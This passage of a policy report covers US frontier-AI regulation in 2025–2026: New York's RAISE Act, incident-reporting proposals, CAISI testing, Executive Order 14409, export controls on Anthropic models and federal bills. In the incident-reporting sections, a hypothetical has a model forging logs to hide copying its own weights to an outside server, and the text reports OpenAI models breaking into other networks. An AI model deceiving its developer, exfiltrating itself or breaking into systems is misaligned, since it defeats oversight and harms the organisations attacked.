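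New York came closer to enacting the stricter approach in June 2025, when its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores wrote the bill, and the AI industry's election spending later targeted Bores. The bill would have required developers to test whether a model posed what the New York State Senate called an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and barred them from releasing one that did. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training compute.

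Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the condition that the legislature rewrite it. In her memorandum, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement became law on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

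The rewrite repealed the original text and replaced it with a close copy of California's. The findings in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also credit AI with advances in "wildfire forecasting and prevention", exactly as California's act does. They refer only to "catastrophic risks", however, and leave out California's examples of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. In a statement quoted in eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, Hochul presented the law as part of a shared standard with California and contrasted it with the federal government's failure to adopt "common-sense regulations that protect the public".

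New York's final RAISE Act dropped the ban on unreasonable releases. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the act also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protection included in earlier drafts. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, one of the most contentious points in the negotiations according to Fisher Phillips. It also created an office, funded by the large developers, within its Department of Financial Services that can require further reports.

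The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement with this office and pay their share of the costs. The statement must identify the company, its main owners and the people officials should contact, and the company must renew it at least every two years. This is registration rather than licensing, because the statement covers the company's identity and not the safety of its models.

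### What incident reporting was meant to do

While the states were debating these bills, two longtermist-funded groups published fuller plans for incident reporting. One was *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from CSET, the Georgetown think tank. It found that existing incident databases depended on volunteers and news reports. One database had linked 2,813 reports to 547 incidents by September 2023, and another had more than 1,100 entries, but the two classified harm differently and were hard to compare.

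Dixon and Frase proposed a hybrid system that would require companies to report certain incidents, invite others to report voluntarily, and let the public and journalists contribute. They drew on healthcare, where voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare, and on transport, where investigators look for the causes of accidents and use the findings to improve safety. They wanted a similar independent investigative agency for AI.

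*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposed requiring companies to report both incidents and near misses. An incident harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A near miss could have caused such harm but did not, through luck or because someone intervened, as when a self-driving car runs a stop sign and no other car is at the junction. Reporting hazards, meaning unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event, would remain voluntary, because requiring reports of every risk could overwhelm the system.

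In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued for AI incident reporting. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, counted more than 10,000 safety incidents in news reports since 2014 and warned that the government was learning of new harms from the press. Most of the examples concerned present or near-term harms, including officials wrongly stopping someone's benefits because of an AI error and a chatbot that had encouraged a Belgian man to end his life. The centre also wanted reports to give early warning of larger harms. It recommended that the government begin with its own use of AI, ask regulators where the worst gaps were, and build the capacity to investigate.

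Experts still disagree about the basic terms. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. California and New York avoided most of this problem by choosing a very narrow one. Under both laws, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
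- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

The table compares the two proposals with the two laws.

| Question | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | CSET | California | New York |
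|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts? | Failures, misuse and harm, including bias and dangerous advice | Many kinds of harm, from injury to violations of rights | The four critical safety incidents | The same four |
| Do near misses count? | Early warnings are one of the aims | Yes | Only deception of the developer | Only deception of the developer |
| Who reports? | Government bodies first | Companies and organizations that build or use AI, with voluntary reports from others | Frontier developers, and the public if it wishes | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
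| To whom? | The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | An independent outside body | The Office of Emergency Services | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How soon? | No deadline in its three recommended steps | "In a timely manner" | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| What happens next? | The government investigates causes | An independent agency investigates serious cases | The office reviews the report and publishes anonymized yearly totals | The same, with the first yearly report due from January 2028 |

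Both states require developers to report incidents and let the public report them voluntarily, which resembles CSET's hybrid system. The governor's working group recommended the same combination in 2025, more than a year after CSET did. But aviation and medicine had used both kinds of reporting for decades, and the laws left out CSET's most distinctive advice, on near misses and independent investigation, so CSET's influence on the final text seems limited.

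The narrow definition spares officials from sorting through trivial reports and makes it easier to prove that a company failed to file a required report. It also gives up much of the benefit that advocates expected from reports of near misses. In California, a company would not have to report the theft of a model that can help design weapons unless the theft had already hurt someone.

### A hypothetical incident under both laws

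Suppose a company in San Francisco with annual revenue of $2 billion uses a frontier model to write software in its own offices, including one in New York. On Monday 1 March 2027, engineers find false entries in the logs of the model's actions. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, they confirm that the model wrote the entries to hide that it had copied its own weights to an outside server. Nobody is hurt, and the incident did not happen during a test.

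1. **Does it count?** Copying the weights does not qualify by itself, because it caused no death or injury. Deceiving the engineers does qualify, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company makes this judgment first. If it decides that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it may conclude that it has nothing to report.
2. **When are the reports due?** If Tuesday's finding establishes a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, New York's 72 hours end at 9 a.m. on Friday 5 March. California's 15 days, counted from the same discovery, end on 17 March.
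3. **What if lives are in danger?** If the copied model begins attacking a hospital's computers, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering the danger. It must still report to both states.
4. **What do the reports contain?** Each gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Neither state requires the technical documents that CSET wanted.
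5. **What if the company stays silent?** California could seek up to $1 million, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. Together that is 0.1% of the company's revenue.

If engineers had blocked the copy before it left the building, CSET's rules would probably still require a near-miss report. Under the two states' laws, the duty to report would again depend only on the deception. The EU's code of practice treats a completed copy as reportable in itself.

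The same gap affects real events, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. California requires a report of such an event only if it injures someone, causes catastrophic damage, or involves the model deceiving its developer in the way the act describes.

Under both acts, every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must report incidents, but only those with revenue above $500 million face civil penalties for failing to do so.

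### What is in force in December 2026

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well it works, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Penalties would be more visible, since the attorney general has to sue for them. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals of incident reports each year, and the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to change the law's definitions, including the compute threshold. This advice gives the state a way to adapt the law, as Newsom had wanted, but only the legislature can change the definitions.

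New York's duties begin in January 2027. Dixon and Frase warned in 2024 that relying on state initiatives would probably produce inconsistent data. The shared definition reduces that problem for now, although New York's office can add requirements. Both states can also accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule, if one is adopted.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

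Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 that July. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The National Law Review noted that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later.

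An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. A court could still strike down a state law that it found to conflict with federal law or the Constitution. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes a court fight over Colorado's AI law, which concerns discrimination rather than catastrophic risk.

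Congress has more power to override the states but has not agreed on how to use it. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

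In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft was stricter on audits than the state laws, since California had dropped mandatory audits when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53. It would probably have suspended both state laws, because they regulate frontier model developers.

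House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates objected to losing state protections. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By late October Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law, so California's law remained in force and New York's was still due to take effect on schedule.

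## Federal model testing after the 2023 order was revoked

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded many of Biden's orders at once, according to the Congressional Research Service. AI developers no longer had to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations, the security of their models or the results of their tests. Owners of very large computing clusters no longer had to report those clusters. The Commerce Department's proposed rule for quarterly reports never took effect.

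The US AI Safety Institute remained part of NIST after the revocation and kept its voluntary agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after the inauguration and later joined Anthropic, according to Goldman's *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026).

### How the Safety Institute became CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that the old standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute's guidelines were voluntary, so it had never had the power to limit them.

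Much of the new mandate resembled the old one. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers, test their models for national security risks and help write voluntary standards. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess AI systems from rival countries, including for hidden backdoors, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, two tasks that reflected the new administration's priorities. The statement did not mention loss of control over AI, which Britain's institute kept on its agenda when it changed its name.

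Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules, welcomed the change. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described it as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The testing record supports this reading. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the administration's priorities.

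According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions of a model with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what the model can do rather than how well it refuses. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

CAISI's workload had grown, but in January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million for it, the same ceiling as in 2024. Congress also approved $55 million for NIST's wider AI research. Britain's institute had about £66 million a year. According to Goldman, even the conservative America First Policy Institute judged CAISI underfunded.

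In spring 2026 Collin Burns, a former member of Anthropic's technical staff, became the center's director, and the administration dismissed him within days. Unnamed officials said nobody had told them about the appointment. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, replaced Burns.

### Mythos and the May draft

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and shared it with the government and a small group of technology companies and banks so they could repair their systems first. The White House then stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access, according to press accounts cited in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

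Officials who had attacked Biden's policies began to plan similar ones. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said future models might have to be "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Anthropic's Jack Clark had made almost the same objection to licensing in 2023.

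The draft order that followed was milder than Hassett's comparison suggested. Under it, companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support, though New Kerala (2026), relaying a CNN report, described a push to shorten the period to around 14 days.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it that day, when some of the invited executives were already on their way to the ceremony. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had called to object, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, both of whom were developing advanced models. Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would become de facto licensing and that a later president could make it compulsory. Trump said the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

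He signed a revised version 12 days later. The main known change was the review period, which fell from 90 days to 30.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order of 2 June 2026 mostly concerns computer security. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text, which tells agencies to strengthen their own systems and to form a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Section 3 covers frontier models. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four parts:

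1. **Benchmarking.** Agencies develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model needs special treatment.
2. **Designation.** The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has reached the threshold and is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask about a model it is still building.
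3. **Government access.** The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. **Early users.** The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days run until the model's release to trusted partners, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out, though press reports often described them as a wait before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have exclusive access, so a public release could come much later or never.

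Section 3 also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers can decline to take part, and a bad test result has no consequence under the order. The Congressional Research Service warned that the system would have gaps if major developers stayed out or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks.

Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the order. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought that it created the basis for a workable system but should have made that system mandatory. Just Security's article focused more on the risks of combining voluntary rules with official discretion. Large developers might welcome a system in which they and the White House jointly decide who gets the best models, since it could strengthen their position against smaller rivals.

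### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by its early August deadline but would not disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and sent edits in late July.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended White House briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

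The framework excludes open models. This is a large exception for a system concerned with hacking, because open models are close behind closed ones in cyber ability.

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September it received 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The administration later declined to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

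Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had led to public reports, so the public now learns less from the testing programme, even though it has grown.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The rule applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI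 Models* (2026).

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. According to a letter from five Democrats (U.S. Senate, 2026), the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days of private negotiation. In a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and deal with security risks proactively.

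The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic called the weakness minor and said other companies' models had it too. The department never published its reasons, so outsiders cannot judge who was right.

The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets the department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips to particular Chinese buyers. Applying one to every foreign user of a commercial AI model was unprecedented.

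Some observers suspected a political motive. In February the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute said the administration's priorities had shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)). There is some evidence for this in the treatment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable as the first Mythos. Kahn reported that the government had examined the expansion of access to GPT-5.5 less closely.

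On 26 June, at the request of government officials, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI said that giving the government such a say over access should not become the "long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

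### Whether this is licensing in practice

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps together created a licensing system, though he accepts that no single step did so. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, he argues, no developer could treat a White House request as optional.

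GPT-5.6 supports him best, because its developer had a finished model and wanted to release it, but waited 12 days for the government's agreement. The export controls literally required a licence, but they are a less typical example because they applied to one company's models after release.

Conner calls the June action a stark contradiction of the order's promise not to require licences. Politically it was, but the promise covers only what section 3 authorizes, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law without breaching the order.

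The practice also lacks most of what supporters of licensing asked for in 2023 and 2024. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to develop safety standards before considering licences. The December 2024 bill from Romney and his colleagues listed the grounds for prohibiting a release and gave officials 90 days to finish a review. In 2026 the government could delay a release, as under licensing, but without the published standard, stated reasons or right of appeal that licensing usually provides.

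Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly made those protections their main demand in a letter to the administration on 3 August. They asked which standards and laws the administration was applying, and how a company could present evidence or appeal. They also argued that unpredictable restrictions helped China. One Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the action against Anthropic. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, that company had to use a Chinese model for the forensic work because American models refused to help.

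De Mooy proposed that a model go on sale automatically when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific law and states its reasons. Anthropic had itself called for a power to block unsafe models through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Some in the industry had begun to want Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

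### The two orders compared

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A published number: more than 10^26 operations in training, with a lower figure for biological models | A classified threshold of cyber capability |
| Who decides | The developer counts its own compute | The director of the NSA |
| Duty on developers | Report training plans, security and test results | None; they may give the government access for up to 30 days |
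| Who tests | The developer, if it chooses to | Government agencies |
| Computing clusters | Owners must report very large ones | Not covered |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| Legal basis | The Defense Production Act | No specific statute |
| Risks named | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control, fraud, bias and job losses, among others | Mainly cyberattacks and theft of American technology |
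| Transparency | Published thresholds and reporting duties | Classified tests and an unpublished framework |

Biden's order legally required developers only to write reports. Under Trump's order, cooperation is voluntary, but if developers cooperate, government experts examine the model itself before release. This is closer to the pre-deployment evaluation that longtermist-funded groups proposed in 2023, but it covers only one of the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed, the ability to find and exploit flaws in computer systems.

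The new trigger can cover a small model with dangerous skills, which a compute threshold would miss. But a developer cannot predict before training how a model will score on a secret test. De Mooy suggested publishing the categories of capability that trigger a review and keeping the test questions classified, much as export rules have long included public limits on computing hardware while agencies kept their methods secret.

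### Did advocates or events produce the second order?

The four tests of influence give a weaker case for longtermist-funded groups here than they did for RAND and Biden's order.

The timing suggests that Mythos prompted the order, although the groups' proposals came three years earlier. The administration had been in office for almost 15 months without planning compulsory or classified testing before release, and it began work on an order within weeks of Anthropic's announcement.

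The wording of the 2026 order has little in common with the 2023 proposals, which relied on compute thresholds, independent auditors and, in several cases, licences. The order contains none of these and explicitly disclaims licensing. Its system of early access for trusted partners looks more like existing company practice. Anthropic had released Mythos to selected organizations, and OpenAI had a "trusted access" programme for GPT-5.5.

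Companies also had the best-documented access. The administration briefed them on the draft, Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump on the day he postponed it, and three leading developers edited the framework. No comparable public record exists for longtermist-funded groups. The comparison is less clear-cut for Anthropic because Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor, but the company had its own reasons to want agreed rules for a model it was already withholding.

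Other people were asking for the same thing, some of them much closer to Trump. In May more than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter organized by the conservative group Humans First, urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. The day after the postponement, the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters supported government testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The poll came too late to shape the draft, but it could have encouraged the White House to revive the order.

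Earlier advocates may have influenced the order indirectly. Mythos gave officials a reason to act, but they could have limited their response to repairing government systems, as section 2 directs. Testing before release was an obvious addition because the American and British institutes had been doing it since 2024. People from the longtermist network, such as Paul Christiano, had helped build that testing expertise. Even so, the Trump administration gave the decisive role to the NSA, which had its own hacking experts.

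By 2026 the administration's justification had changed as well. The order presents advanced AI as a source of national strength with "new national security considerations" and mentions neither extinction nor future generations. Longtermists had used the security argument in 2023 alongside their own arguments about extinction and future generations.

### The bills before Congress

Congress could supply the legal basis that the order lacks. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed one before Mythos, in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* of September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and could not release a model if they refused, but they would not have to pass the tests. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill dropped the licences proposed in the senators'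 2023 framework, but added loss of control, which the framework had left out, to the dangers to be examined.

In the House, the draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released with Lori Trahan in June 2026 had more momentum. The 269-page text combined rules for frontier developers with a three-year freeze on state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). The frontier rules closely follow the California and New York laws and a similar bill in Illinois, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft also uses the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's revoked order.

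Safety advocates were divided over the proposal's overriding of state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but judged that overriding so many state laws would make it harmful on balance. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it because it would override state laws, according to Roll Call. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which became the main AI safety bill before Congress.

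Existential risk was a more open motive for a Senate bill that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. According to IAPP, the negotiations were largely a response to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, quoted sources who considered it the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. In public, Klobuchar spoke only of "commonsense guardrails".

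Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

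The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The figures match those in California's SB 53, but that law uses them to decide which risks a company must plan for, and it does not require the harm to be imminent. The imminence requirement matters because a model that could help someone design a pathogen might be extremely dangerous even if nobody was yet planning to use it. By the time officials could prove an attack was imminent, blocking the release might be too late.

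Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. The June export controls support his point, since the Commerce Department had imposed them without having to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic had lost 18 days of sales to those controls, so it had an obvious reason to want a stricter test for the government to meet.

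Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language and did not include everything it wanted Congress to pass. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company circulating a bill is showing lawmakers what it would accept. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic agreed to revise the draft. Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report that the Senate negotiators had come close to proposing their bill, but that disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold.

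## The dispute over the donors, 2023 to 2026

As governments adopted parts of the five proposals, the donors behind them became a political issue. In 2023, researchers who study bias and surveillance complained that talk of catastrophe would push those harms off the agenda. Other critics, including some who want stricter rules, think the donors are too close to AI companies. The Trump administration accuses an organized movement of frightening the public to win regulation.

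### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that the network's concern with speculative dangers was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She worried that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian said this could happen because Congress gives technology so little time: "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention". A bill about biological weapons could take the place of one about biased hiring software, even if most lawmakers supported both.

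Critics outside Washington made the same complaint. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The Lords committee did not, however, rule out a catastrophe.

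RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts "can, and should, discuss catastrophic AI risks at the same time" as other effects. That is a good answer for a think tank, which can hire another researcher, but a weaker one for Congress, which can't easily add time for hearings and votes.

Some critics also argue that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful and so attracts investment, which helps the companies causing present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT brought in the investment and that the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction.

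### What the experiments found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

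The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance. If none of the effects existed, and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, the expected number of false positives would be:

69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

They therefore corrected their results for the number of tests. The table shows what the headlines about extinction did.

| What participants rated | Scale | Experiment | Effect | Significant after correction? |
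|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 to 5 | February | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 to 5 | June | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1 to 5 | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1 to 5 | June | +0.12 | No |
| Impact of present harms if they occur | 1 to 10 | May | −0.42 | Narrowly no |
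| Impact of present harms if they occur | 1 to 10 | June | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | May | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | June | +0.07 | No |

The drop of 0.42 in May is the only result that suggests distraction, and it did not reappear in the larger June experiment. Participants in every group in June also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

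This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary people care less about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about legislators, because a survey participant can rate every danger highly, while a committee chair has to decide which bill gets a hearing. Opinion polls have the same limitation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

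The evidence from the policies is mixed. Biden's 2023 order covered fraud, discrimination and workers' rights as well as frontier models, and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework dealt mostly with familiar harms. Work on AI's present effects also still had funding: in November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for it. Raji and Venkatasubramanian's fear looks more justified in the specialized bodies that came later. Britain's institute dropped its early language about bias. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories whose models pose systemic risk must always examine weapons and loss of control, but not discrimination.

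### Ties between the donors and AI companies

Dustin Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. He told Politico he had invested for the same reason he gave to charity, to address "safety and security issues around transformative AI". He moved the stake to his charity in 2025, but while the charity holds the shares, it has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

The personal ties are just as close. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and Anthropic later hired him, as Fortune (2025) reported. Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board while he ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, though the foundation said he had no financial interest in the company. FTX, the exchange that financed the Future Fund, invested $500 million in Anthropic. The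 stake sold for $884 million in 2024, which went towards repaying FTX's customers.

Future gifts could be far larger than past ones. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company reached a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company has pledged 5% of its shares. If that means 5% of the whole company, the pledge is worth:

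0.05 × $1.5 trillion = $75 billion

That is almost 19 times the $4 billion that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had given to all causes by November 2025. Nobody knows how much will go to AI policy, and the share price could fall. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that possible recipients remember what happened to groups that relied on FTX.

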